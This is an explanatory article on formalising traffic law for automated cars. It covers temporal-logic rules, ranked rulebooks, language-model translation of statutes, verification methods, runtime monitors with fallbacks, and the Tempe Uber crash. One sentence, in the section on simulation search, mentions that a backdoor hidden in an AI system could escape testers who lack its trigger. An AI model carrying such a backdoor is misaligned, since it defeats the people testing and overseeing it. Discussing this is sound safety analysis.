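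About 90% of drivers at two real junctions obeyed the stop-sign rule. This is fairly low, given that most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign and so could not break the rule. Some drivers rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just past it. Driving software that copied the habit of rolling through has been recalled. The rule also requires a car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. The three seconds is an adjustable setting, so the 90% partly depends on that choice. In a separate test, 18% of simulated cars with random behaviour broke the traffic-light rule, but this is not evidence of how people drive.

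The junction formulas leave out pedestrians, cyclists and crossings, and assume that nothing blocks the ego car's view, so they do not apply to the scene with the parked van. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) covers only dual carriageways. Manas and colleagues list formalising even one country's complete traffic code as an open problem.

### What resists translation

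Traffic law is worded vaguely partly because courts have to judge cases with little evidence, according to the motorway study, and an exact limit is of little use if nobody measured the distance. Automated cars record what happens around them, which removes this reason for vagueness. Vagueness is still useful, though, because a word like "reasonable" lets a court deal with situations that legislators did not foresee.

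One way to make such words precise is to measure what drivers normally do. Manas and colleagues describe a monitor whose developers studied hundreds of lane changes to decide how far a car can drift sideways before it interferes with others. Another project allows cars to exceed the speed limit by 5%, to match how police enforce it. Basing rules on common practice seems sensible for matters of courtesy but risky for safety. If engineers had used the motorway recordings to set the legal following distance, the limit would have partly reflected the habits of the 37% who drove too close.

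Exceptions are also hard to formalise. Manas and colleagues describe a system that adds a layer of exceptions to the base rule "do not cross a solid line". One exception allows a car to cross the line with caution to get past a stalled vehicle. The system can then record whether a violation was justified. But "with caution" is as vague as the wording the formal rules were supposed to replace, and no list of exceptions is complete. The law deals with the remaining cases through the defence of necessity, which can excuse a driver who breaks a rule to prevent greater harm. Formalising that defence would require a way to compare harms.

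Rules also differ between countries. Turning right at a red light is legal in most American states but illegal in some countries. In Germany it is legal after a full stop if there is a green arrow sign. Engineers can store each country's rules separately and load the right set at the border, but the predicates may have to change too. The German rule depends on the sign, so the car's state has to include whether one is present.

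Rules about intentions are the hardest to check while driving. Under German law, drivers are expected to consider vehicles joining the motorway. The motorway study words this as a rule that a car must not move into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead is "about to enter" from the slip road. The formula replaces "about to enter" with "eventually enters". This works for a recording, because the program can look ahead to see whether the vehicle entered, but a moving car has to predict it.

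"Eventually" also has no time limit in this formula, which makes the rule far too strict on long journeys. If the ego car is in the left lane while another car is joining, it breaks the rule by moving right at any later time, even ten minutes after the other car has gone. The test on recorded traffic could not reveal this, because the recordings included no slip roads and Maierhofer and colleagues left the rule out.

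*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) checks a rule about the future separately for each action the ego car could take. Its example rule requires a time to collision of more than two seconds. The ego car travels at 5 metres per second towards a point where its lane splits in two, and in each new lane another car is 5.5 metres ahead. The car on the left also travels at 5 metres per second, so the ego car would never reach it. The car on the right travels at 2 metres per second, so the ego car would hit it after 1.8 seconds. The program therefore reports that the scene is safe if the ego car goes left and unsafe if it goes right. If the ego car slows to 2 metres per second, it no longer reaches the split within two seconds, so the rule is no longer violated.

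A check takes well under a millisecond, which is fast enough to use while driving. But MakSafe assumes that every other car keeps its present acceleration, and Labzhaniia and colleagues have not yet proved that its checks are sound. The two-second rule also allows extreme tailgating, because two cars travelling 1 metre apart at 108 kilometres an hour have an infinite time to collision as long as their speeds are equal. The German rule forbids this because it accounts for the possibility that the car ahead brakes.

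### Translation by language models

Formalising laws by hand is slow. Of the 207 sections of Virginia's driving code, researchers had identified 114 as relevant to automated driving but had written formulas for only six. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to speed up formalisation.

The NeuroSTAR system uses two language models, each at two settings, to translate the same text into four candidate formulas. It converts each formula into an automaton and searches for sequences of events that some formulas allow and others forbid. A language model then judges whether each sequence fits the original text, and the system uses these judgements to revise the formulas until they largely agree. Judging one concrete sequence is easier for a language model than writing a complete formula.

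Saha and colleagues first tested NeuroSTAR on four existing sets of sentences with known translations. They had to clean these up, because some translations were wrong and 76% of the test examples in one set also appeared in its training data. For two of the sets, they also made versions without ambiguous sentences. Each score is the percentage of formulas that were logically equivalent to the correct one.

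| Test set | NeuroSTAR | Same models, prompted once |
|---|---|---|
| ConfoNL (instructions for robots) | 87.8 | 86.2 |
| SynthNL (artificial sentences) | 75.8 | 76.5 |
| SpecNL | 92.9 | 87.5 |
| LangNL | 94.1 | 89.7 |
| ConfoNL without ambiguous sentences | 96.4 | 93.4 |
| SynthNL without ambiguous sentences | 100 | 97.4 |

On the two unambiguous sets, NeuroSTAR beats an earlier translation system by 8 and 18 percentage points, but it beats simple prompting of the same models by only about 3 points. Simple prompting also beats the earlier system, which ran on one of the same models, so NeuroSTAR's comparison of formulas accounts for less than half of the gain.

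Real laws are much harder to formalize than the sentences in ConfoNL, which average 9 words. Sections of the Virginia code average 273. The four first attempts were equivalent for 87% of the ConfoNL sentences but only 25% of the Virginia sections.

No correct formulas exist for most of the Virginia code, so Saha and colleagues used a partial test. For each formula, they generated one of the shortest sequences of events that violates it and judged whether that sequence also breaks the law. The sequence broke the law for 89 of 106 sections (83.9%). A formula that fails this test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. The test can detect formulas that are too strict but not those that are too lenient, which are worse for safety.

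NeuroSTAR's formula for emergency vehicles, which Saha and colleagues present as a good example, has this problem. The law requires drivers to pull over as quickly as conditions permit and wait until the emergency vehicle has passed. With shorter names, the formula is:

**G ((siren ∧ ¬officer) → F (pulled_over ∧ (pulled_over W (¬siren ∨ officer))))**

Here "siren" means that an emergency vehicle is approaching with its siren and lights on, and "officer" means that a police officer is directing traffic. F sets no deadline, so a driver can block an ambulance for five minutes, drive home and park at the side of the road. By then no siren is approaching, so the formula is satisfied. A driver who never pulls over breaks both the formula and the law, so testing a single violation might not reveal the mistake.

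Saha and colleagues identify missing vocabulary as the main weakness. A language model had listed 352 predicates for the formulas to use, but these often didn't cover what a law needed. A section that defines aggressive driving through speeding, following too closely and other acts became "the car never drives aggressively", which leaves aggressive driving undefined. The formulas often omitted exact distances and speeds for the same reason.

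Manas and colleagues describe a safer alternative, in which legal experts write rules in a restricted form of English that an ordinary program converts into logic. The program always translates the same sentence the same way. The experts still have to decide what the law means, but they can read and correct the result without knowing temporal logic.

### When two rules cannot both be obeyed

Even perfectly translated rules can conflict. Suppose one rule forbids a car to cross a solid line, and another requires 1.5 metres of clearance from cyclists. A car 2 metres wide is queuing at a red light in a lane 3.25 metres wide when a cyclist rides up between it and the kerb, taking up the metre of road next to the kerb. If the car is as close to the line as it can be, the clearance is 0.25 metres, and providing 1.5 metres would put the car 1.25 metres over the line. The car cannot satisfy both rules,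 although each is reasonable and the car made no driving error.

Graded scores measure how badly a trajectory breaks each rule, but they don't show which rule matters more. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) gives each rule both a violation score and a place in a priority order. A score of 0 means that a trajectory obeys the rule, and a higher score means a worse violation. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds spent above it. For collisions with people, it might be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that braking lowers the score even when the car cannot avoid a crash.

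Such a set of rules is called a rulebook. The priority order need not rank every pair of rules. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less.

Suppose the same car now catches up with a cyclist on the open road. The cyclist rides at 5 metres per second, the car would otherwise travel at 15, and the solid line continues for another 300 metres. The car has three options, none of which involves a collision:

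| Trajectory | Missing clearance | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cyclist until the line ends | 0 | 0 | 40 s |
| Pass inside the lane | 1.25 m | 0 | 0 |
| Pass over the line | 0 | 1.25 m | 0 |

The rulebook ranks "no collision" highest and "no delay" lowest. The clearance and line rules are in between, and neither outranks the other. Following the cyclist is worse than passing only for delay. It beats passing inside the lane because it does better on clearance, and it beats passing over the line because it does better on the line rule, both of which outrank delay. Neither way of passing ranks above the other, since each violates one of the middle rules more and no higher rule separates them.

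Censi and colleagues consider unranked pairs useful because they leave developers free to decide details that don't matter to the people who wrote the rulebook. But how the car passes matters a great deal to the cyclist. If someone later ranks the clearance rule above the line rule, passing over the line becomes the second-best choice, and following remains the best. If they also rank delay above the line rule, the car crosses the line straight away instead of waiting. A small change in the order can therefore determine whether a car breaks the law routinely or only when it has to.

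The 2019 paper proves that engineers can rank two previously unranked rules, merge rules of equal priority, or add a new rule at the bottom of a rulebook without reversing any existing preference between two trajectories. This lets countries share a basic rulebook and add their own details. However, a national rule that belongs near the top cannot be added this way, because inserting it there could reverse existing preferences.

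The order of the rules is a moral and political choice, which Censi and colleagues would ideally leave to national regulations after a public debate. One of their examples splits the collision rule in two and puts avoiding collisions that are the ego car's fault above avoiding those that another driver causes. A car with an obstacle in its lane then hits the obstacle instead of swerving into oncoming traffic. But under a strict order, the car would also accept a fatal crash caused by someone else to avoid scratching a parked car through its own fault, which few people would want.

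### Planning the smallest violation

A car has to choose one trajectory, so its planning software needs a ranking that covers every pair of rules. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) require that for any two rules, either one has higher priority or both have equal priority. Their planner first tries to satisfy all the rules. If it can't, it relaxes rules according to their priority while keeping the violations as small as possible.

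If every rule has its own rank, the planner orders trajectories lexicographically, like words in a dictionary. It compares two trajectories on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only if they tie. Halder and colleagues illustrate this with a broken-down vehicle that blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision comes first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. They grade each trajectory on every rule, where 0 means no violation. The best trajectory drives around the vehicle and returns to the lane, with grades of (0, 1, 1). Next come two that fail to return, with (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 3), then one that stays in the lane but makes little progress, with (0, 5, 0). The worst trajectory collides and has grades of (1, 4, 0).

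Comparing exact scores would be too sensitive to small differences. A trajectory with scores of 3.005 and 100 would beat one with 3.006 and 2, because a negligible difference on the first rule makes the second irrelevant. Halder and colleagues therefore divide the scores into intervals and compare only the interval numbers. The planner can then join these into one number, with the most important rule first, as the hundreds digit comes before the tens. Standard software can minimise this number.

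Rounding makes two trajectories in the same interval count as tied even if one is slightly worse, so a less important rule can rank the worse one higher. Using more intervals reduces this problem. In 10,000 simple test problems, the average error fell considerably as Halder and colleagues added intervals.

They also tested the new method with 12 rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The usual method, which optimises one rule at a time while preserving the results for earlier rules, failed to find a solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. In the others, both methods found nearly equally good trajectories, but the new one took 0.38 seconds on average instead of 4.9. That may still be too slow, because each planning step in the experiments covered only 0.2 seconds of driving.

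In a simulated junction, the ego car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and then braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. The planner did not predict the cut-in because it models other road users as moving at constant velocity. The trajectory that violates the rules least in the model may therefore not be the best one on the road. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automatic checker approve any plan that deliberately breaks a rule, with an emergency manoeuvre as the fallback.

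In the experiment, the planner's choices depend heavily on how the rules are graded and ranked. The collision rule has only two grades, so if every trajectory ends in a crash, the rule doesn't distinguish a gentle crash from a severe one. More grades would fix this. The ranking also puts staying in the lane above giving way at junctions, so a car that could satisfy only one of these would keep to its lane and fail to give way. That is hard to defend if the alternative is to drift slightly over a line.

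Weighted sums avoid such extreme results because a large violation of a minor rule can outweigh a tiny violation of a major one. But the weights need careful tuning, and Halder and colleagues note that suitable weights vary greatly between scenarios. A strict order is easier to read and debate. It works best when the top rules have clear limits that a car can usually satisfy completely, so the lower rules still have some influence.

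### The competent and careful driver

The United Nations regulations of 24 June 2026 on automated driving set less formal requirements. An automated driving system must pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must show this through a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence.

Engineers could formalise much of the comparison with a human driver by writing that driver as a second policy in the same world model. The specification could then require the automated car to avoid every collision that this reference driver would avoid. Suppose the reference driver approaches the crossing at 10 metres per second, reacts after one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, stopping in 18.3 metres. An automated car that brakes equally hard but reacts in 0.3 seconds needs only 11.3 metres from the same speed,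 but 20.5 metres from 14 metres per second. If a child steps out 19 metres ahead, the reference driver would stop in time, but the automated car travelling at 14 metres per second would hit the child and violate the specification, despite its faster reactions.

In this example, competence depends mostly on reaction time and braking, which researchers can measure, while care depends mostly on how fast someone drives past a parked van when nobody is in sight. Recordings show how fast people drive there, but many of those drivers may not be careful. Someone therefore has to choose what speed counts as careful, and that choice largely determines how strict the standard is.

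It also matters whether the car must match the reference driver in every situation or only on average, since an average can hide extra risk to pedestrians. Xiao and colleagues describe a stricter test, which rejects a trajectory if their software can find another that breaks the ranked rules less. Even a careful human driver would often fail this test.

"No unreasonable risk" is easy to write as a formula, but only after someone has set a limit on the probability of each type of harm. A safety case can include proofs, but an assessor still has to judge whether the world model matches real roads and whether the evidence is sufficient. Formal traffic rules can make parts of that judgement easier because they let the assessor see exactly which rule a car broke, by how much, and which higher-priority rule took precedence.

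## Checking a driving policy before and during a journey

Once engineers have a world model and formal rules, they can check whether a driving policy obeys the rules in that model. They can do much of this before the car drives, but other checks have to run during the journey because nobody can confirm in advance that every road will match the model.

### What a verifier receives and returns

A verifier receives the policy, the world model and the specification. Ideally it returns a bound on the chance of a violation, with a proof that others can check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, however hard it was to find, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that found it. The verifier may instead return a counterexample, or run out of time without an answer.

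Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which gives a bound with a proof people can read. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing. At Levels 6 and 7, a search would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and at Level 8 engineers also know how much it has left to cover. Only Levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees.

Four methods are common for driving:

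| Method | What a pass establishes | Main cost | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | No run of the model breaks the rule | Expert work and a simple model | The rule may be false in the model, or the proof attempt was poor |
| Reachable sets | The plan avoids every modelled position of other road users for a few seconds | Repeating the calculation throughout the journey | A collision may be possible, or the calculated sets are too large |
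| Probabilistic model checking | The risk in the model is within the limit | Finding every probability and keeping the number of states manageable | The policy exceeds the limit in the model |
| Guided search in simulation | Nothing by itself | Many simulator runs | The policy breaks the rule in at least one simulated run |

### Proving a rule for every run

Theorem proving can cover infinitely many situations at once. Strauss and Mitsch's proof for the RSS following distance, for example, holds for journeys of any length and for every reaction time and braking limit that meets its assumptions. But someone has to find an invariant, and the model has to be simple enough for the prover to handle the arithmetic.

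A failed proof is not evidence of danger, because the invariant may leave out something the proof needs. Suppose an engineer tries to prove the same claim with the invariant "the ego car is behind the lead car". This is true throughout every run, but it leaves out speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second one metre behind a stationary car satisfies the invariant and then crashes, so the prover rejects the attempt, even though no run of the model reaches that situation.

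Engineers can search for a crash to find out whether the model or the proof is at fault. For example, any crash in the Python version that Strauss and Mitsch generated is also possible in their model, apart from rounding errors.

### Where the car ahead could be

A reachable set contains every state that a road user could occupy at a given time under the world model. Suppose the ego car and the lead car are 15 metres apart, both travelling at 20 metres per second, and the lead car may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 2. After one second, the lead car's rear bumper is between 15 + 20 − 4 = 31 metres and 15 + 20 + 1 = 36 metres ahead of where the ego car's front bumper started.

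| Time | Lead car's rear bumper | Ego car holds its speed | Ego car brakes at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 s | 31 to 36 m | 20 m | 18 m |
| 2 s | 39 to 59 m | 40 m | 32 m |

If the ego car holds its speed, its front bumper reaches 40 metres after two seconds. This is inside the lead car's range, so the verifier rejects the plan. If the ego car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stays at least 7 metres clear.

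But passing a two-second check does not make the second plan safe. If the lead car keeps braking at 8, it stops at the 40-metre mark. The ego car needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the lead car after about 2.8 seconds. If the ego car switches to braking at 8 after two seconds, it stops at 41 metres, which is one metre too far. If it switches after one second, it stops at 34 metres. The verifier can therefore approve one second of gentle braking, provided the car has full braking ready as a backup and checks again before the second is over.

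The sets in this example are exact because the cars move along a line. When cars can also steer, software usually calculates larger sets that enclose the exact ones. A plan that avoids the larger set also avoids the exact one, but an overlap with the larger set may be a false alarm.

### Screening a language model's driving decisions

*SanDRA* uses reachable sets to check the decisions of a language model. The program describes the traffic in words, and the language model ranks three actions. Each combines a speed choice (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane choice (stay, go left or go right). The program translates each action into temporal logic. "Accelerate", for example, means that acceleration always stays above 0.2 metres per second squared. The program then adds formal traffic rules and calculates the set of states the car could reach while performing the action, obeying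 the rules and avoiding other road users. If this set becomes empty, the program rejects the action and tries the next. If it rejects all three, the car follows a fail-safe path, such as braking to a standstill.

An approval is weaker evidence than a rejection because the exact set is generally infeasible to compute, so the program uses a larger one. If the larger set is empty, the exact set is too, and no safe path exists. But the larger set can contain states even when there is no safe path, so a planner still has to find a path inside it. The long-term guarantee comes from the fail-safe path, which the system calculates separately.

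In one German street scene, the ego car approached a junction at 7.7 metres per second with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o's first two choices involved moving into the right-hand lane, and the program rejected both because of possible collisions. GPT-4o's third choice, to slow down and stay in lane, passed the collision check but failed when the program also checked the traffic rules. The car was too close to the one ahead to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids. The program therefore chose the fail-safe path.

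The developers also tested SanDRA on 800 recorded urban scenes. On average, at least one of GPT-4o's three suggestions passed in 99.8% of cases. The check used the paths that other road users actually took and left out the traffic rules, so a pass shows only that the action would have been safe in hindsight.

In a more demanding motorway simulation, the developers compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check, across three settings. Each setting had 30 six-second runs, three for each of ten traffic situations. SanDRA predicted other cars' movements either as a single most likely path or as the set of all positions possible under the model.

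| System | Collision-free, 4 lanes, lighter traffic | Collision-free, 4 lanes, denser traffic | Collision-free, 5 lanes, denser traffic | Time in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | None |
| SanDRA, likely paths | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 6.5–7.3% |
| SanDRA, likely paths and traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 25.0–26.1% |
| SanDRA, all positions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.8–7.9% |
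| SanDRA, all positions and traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.8–26.9% |

Checking only likely paths gave little protection, and in lighter traffic it did worse than DiLu. The versions that checked all positions had no collisions, as the theory predicts. Each of them drove for only nine minutes in total, so this result adds little to the theoretical argument. The simulated drivers may also behave better than real ones.

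Adding the traffic rules at least tripled the time the ego car spent in fail-safe mode. In the denser four-lane setting, it also reduced the average distance travelled from 88.6 to 70.1 metres. Even then, the ego car obeyed all three rules in only about 20 of 30 time steps. The developers say most runs began with the cars too close together, so the ego car had to brake hard first.

The safety check took 0.033 seconds on average, but a complete decision took 5.56 seconds with GPT-4o and 0.67 with a small Qwen3 model. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 111 metres in 5.56 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations of actions without a language model was faster than using either model. The system can therefore find a safe action without the language model, though the model is useful for choosing among safe actions.

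### Calculating the chance of a violation

A model checker examines the states of a finite model to determine whether the model meets a specification. If the model has no probabilities, the answer is yes or no. *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes a junction with traffic lights, where one type of pedestrian obeys the lights and another may cross on red. A car that drives whenever its light is green can hit a pedestrian who crosses on red, so the answer depends on which types of pedestrian the modeller includes.

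A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely a violation is. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use one to study how camera errors affect a car. There may be a pedestrian, another object or nothing beside the road. The car must stop just before a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise. A confusion matrix gives the probability of each label, given what is really there. For every state of the car, the researchers work out what the controller would do after each label and give that move the label's probability. The result is a Markov chain, a model with fixed probabilities for moving between states, and standard software can calculate how likely the chain is to satisfy the rules.

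Suppose the camera recognises a pedestrian with probability 0.9 in each image and wrongly reports one with probability 0.05. The car receives two images before it must commit to an action, and their errors are independent.

| Controller | Stops for a pedestrian | Stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes if either image shows a pedestrian | 99% | 9.75% |
| Brakes only if both images show a pedestrian | 81% | 0.25% |

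The same camera therefore gives very different results depending on the controller. Badithela and colleagues also found that minimising missed pedestrians is not always the best way to satisfy the full set of rules, because the car may then stop too often for no reason.

The result is exact for the model, so a risk above the limit is a real failure in the model. But the number of states grows quickly with the number of road users. If each road user can have 100 positions and 20 speeds, two of them have 4 million combinations, three have 8 billion and four have 16 trillion. Badithela and colleagues report that the programs PRISM and Storm have handled models with billions of states, which is enough for about three road users at this level of detail.

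Their example also leaves out the pedestrian's movement. *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments* (2012) models it with one Markov chain for a person who decides to cross and another for a person who doesn't, and the car is not told which one applies.

### Searching for a crash in simulation

Guided search uses the results of earlier simulations to focus later ones on the cases most likely to cause a failure. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) apply it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their program varies the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. It describes the failures it finds as temporal-logic formulas, which engineers can read. In one failure, the pedestrian accelerates into the road and hits the car just as it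 passes the crossing.

Such a result proves that the policy can fail in the simulator. Engineers then have to decide whether the failure matters. For example, if a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car, the collision violates a "no collision" rule but may not violate a rule about collisions the car causes. The engineers also have to check whether the failure can happen on a real road.

A search that finds no violation does not by itself prove that the policy is safe. Suppose a program varies a pedestrian's starting time in steps of a tenth of a second and finds no crash in 100 runs. The car might still hit anyone who starts between 4.32 and 4.37 seconds. Random sampling would give a statistical bound on the failure rate in the simulator, but a guided search does not choose its runs at random, so counting them gives no such bound. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme case,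 in which someone hides a backdoor in an AI system and testers cannot realistically find it without knowing its trigger.

With additional information, a search that finds no collision can guarantee that there are none. If engineers could prove that shifting the start by up to 0.05 seconds changes the closest distance by at most 0.2 metres, and the car stayed more than 0.2 metres away in all 100 runs, the runs would also rule out a collision at every starting time in between. Such a limit is hard to prove for real driving software, because a tiny change in an image can determine whether the car brakes.

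### From a proof to a runtime monitor

A proof shows that the model is safe, and a runtime monitor checks whether the observed motion is consistent with the model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes how to derive such a monitor from a model that has been proved safe.

The method takes two successive measurements and checks whether any run of the model leads from the first to the second. Doing this from scratch while driving would be slow, so a theorem prover reduces the check to arithmetic in advance. The car then inserts the measured numbers. If the first state was safe and the check passes, the safety proof also covers the second state.

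Strauss and Mitsch derive a monitor from their two-car model. Let a₁ be the ego car's acceleration, a₂ the lead car's and D the RSS safe distance. With the limits from the earlier worked example, and leaving out the conditions for stopped cars and the clock, the check is:

**(gap ≥ D and −8 ≤ a₁ ≤ 2 and −8 ≤ a₂ ≤ 2) or (gap ≤ D and a₁ ≤ −4 and a₂ ≥ −8)**

The gap and speeds come from the first measurement and the accelerations from the second. When both cars travel at 20 metres per second, D is 56.5 metres.

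| Gap | a₁ | a₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1 | −2 | Passes |
| 56 m | 1 | −2 | Alarm, because the ego car should be braking |
| 56 m | −4.5 | −9 | Alarm, because the lead car is braking harder than the model allows |

This formula covers only the cars' choices of acceleration. Another check can compare their motion with the equations. For example, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second should be travelling at 19.6 after a tenth of a second. If it is travelling at 19.9, it is slowing at only a quarter of the expected rate. In slides on ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer distinguish a monitor for the model, one for the controller's choices and one that predicts whether the car will remain safe until the next check.

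Strauss and Mitsch tested their monitor in a simulation with a faulty controller, which kept accelerating for one step after it should have started braking. The monitor raised an alarm at that step. Braking immediately would have prevented the crash, but the simulation let the faulty controller continue, and the cars collided. If a simulated crash happens without an earlier alarm, the model is faulty, because it allowed every step that led to the crash.

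### Why the car needs a fallback

An ordinary program can often stop when it detects an error, but a car whose software switches off at 20 metres per second keeps rolling. As *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) puts it, "there is no way of reverting time". A monitor that checks only the safety rule itself would also react too late. A car that must stay 30 centimetres from other vehicles might need 33 metres to stop, so its monitor has to check the stopping distance instead.

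The car therefore needs a simple, verified controller that can take over, like the fallback that Eberhart and colleagues built for pulling over. But a system with two controllers could switch between them forever and never finish its journey. Eberhart and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of switches, or by making the fallback run for a minimum time and ending switching after a deadline.

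Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback can always recover from a bad command if the monitor catches the command before it takes effect. When the road behaves differently from the model, recovery is guaranteed if the fallback takes over as the deviation starts, but the monitor can detect the deviation only afterwards. The 2016 paper therefore guarantees safety only if there is a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model. Without that limit, the fallback may still help, but recovery is not guaranteed.

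Suppose the ego car follows at the RSS distance of 56.5 metres and the lead car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, as the model allows. The ego car brakes immediately, but it is on ice and can slow at only 1 metre per second squared. The monitor detects this within a tenth of a second, but its only fallback is the same braking. The car needs 200 metres to stop and has only 81.5 metres available, so it hits the lead car at about 15 metres per second. To prevent this, the system would have had to detect the ice and slow down before the lead car braked. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors to trigger backup behaviour predictively.

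Measurement errors can also delay an alarm. Suppose the model allows the lead car to brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, but the car brakes at 10. The sensor measures its speed ten times a second, to within 0.5 metres per second. Between two measurements, the car slows by 1 metre per second. The model allows a fall of 0.8, and sensor error could account for another 1, so a monitor that compares only successive measurements might never detect the violation.

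A monitor that takes all earlier measurements into account does better. After half a second, the lead car has slowed by 5 metres per second, the most that the model and sensor error together allow. If the measurements are close to the true speed, the monitor raises the alarm at the next one. Mitsch and Platzer developed such a monitor, which stores a running range of possible true values instead of the full history.

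### What the sensors have to get right

All these checks rely on what the car can perceive. Engineers can write a rule for the whole car, such as a minimum distance from obstacles, even though they cannot define "correctly recognises a pedestrian". Such a rule also reflects that some recognition errors matter more than others. The car may brake in the same way if it mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, but it could kill a pedestrian it mistakes for empty road.

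The guarantee then depends on an assumption about the sensors. For example, engineers might assume that the car detects everyone on the crossing within half a second and locates them to within half a metre. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 13.8 metres to stop safely: 5 for detection, 8.3 for braking and 0.5 for the error in location. If detection takes 1.5 seconds, it needs 23.8 metres. In the Californian track test that ended in a collision, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, so the half-second assumption would have been false.

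Engineers can test such an assumption on labelled images, but average results can be misleading. Badithela and colleagues note that detection can vary greatly between seemingly similar scenes, for example with the angle of the sun. If a camera misses 1% of pedestrians overall and all the misses occur in the tenth of images with low sun, it misses 10% of pedestrians in those conditions. Errors can also persist from one image to the next. In the two-image example above, the chance of stopping for a pedestrian falls from 99% to 90% if a mistake on the first image always recurs on the second.

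A runtime monitor may not detect that a pedestrian is missing from the sensor data. Mitsch and Platzer assume that each measurement is within a fixed margin of the true value, and they leave faulty sensors to other software. If the sensors miss a child on the crossing, two successive measurements show an empty crossing. The model allows this, so the monitor raises no alarm.

A car can rely less on recognition by treating every area as occupied until its sensors show that the area is clear. It must then approach the parked van slowly enough to stop for someone who might be behind it, even if the sensors have detected no one. This still assumes that the sensors are right when they report an area as clear, but engineers can test that without defining what a pedestrian looks like.

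## What crashes and recalls reveal about missing states and missing rules

When an automated car crashes or breaks the law, the cause may be a model error or a specification error. In a model error, the car's description of the world omitted or misrepresented something that mattered, so a sensible rule led to a bad action. In a specification error, the car followed its rules, but the rules did not express what people wanted. Investigators can tell the two apart by asking what the car would have done with the true facts and the same rules. The error was in the model if the car would have behaved acceptably, and in the rules if it would have done the same thing.

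The official documents on the cases below describe how each car's software predicted other people's movements and chose between actions. These functions played roles similar to those of a world model and a specification, though the documents don't describe formal versions of either. A verifier's world model is separate from the car's own predictions, so it can expose a gap in the software, but only if the people who wrote it thought of something the software's developers forgot.

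### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. The car had been travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the software classified her and where it expected her to go:

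| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
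| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and, without that history, usually treated it as stationary. If the new classification lasted, the software assumed the object had a goal typical of its class, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to continue along its lane. It never predicted that the woman would walk across the road.

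Even a correct classification might not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that they would cross, it had to extrapolate their movement, which it could do only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The missing state variable was the object's past positions, kept regardless of its label. Two positions would have been enough for a rough prediction. From the distances in the NTSB's account, the woman walked about 3 metres in the 1.7 seconds after the first detection and still had to cross a lane about 4.1 metres wide to reach the car's lane. At that pace, she would enter the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before the impact, which is roughly what happened. The software could have made this prediction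 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 74 metres from the point of impact. Within its own braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have waited another 1.5 seconds before braking.

A formal world model might have exposed this gap, because writing one would have required stating where people can enter the road. If the model had allowed people to enter only at crosswalks, one recording of someone crossing elsewhere would have refuted it. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk. A formal rule against hitting people would not have exposed the gap, because nobody disputed that rule.

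Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That version also included other changes, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of these two.

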